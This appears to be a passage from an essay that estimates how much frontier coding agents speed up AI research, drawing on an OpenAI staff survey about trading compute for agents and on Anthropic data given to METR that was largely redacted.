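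In its November survey, OpenAI asked staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30% of their team's compute. Taken literally, this means a team with agents and 70% of its compute is as well off as a team with all of its compute and no agents, so the agents are worth about 1.4x, or 0.15 OOMs. This figure refers to compute for research, not for training one model, and it is based on people's guesses about a hypothetical trade. It also values the whole agent, including the base model. Still, it is an estimate of what agents are worth to an AI researcher, which no benchmark conversion has provided.

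Better evidence exists but isn't public. Zvi quotes METR's list of the data it received, which included Anthropic's historical figures for algorithmic efficiency and model strength in both initial training and reinforcement learning. Those figures are close to what one would need to separate scaling from unhobbling at one company. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promises a report with the company's own analysis. He defends keeping the exact causes of the speed-up secret, partly because other developers could use them to speed up too.
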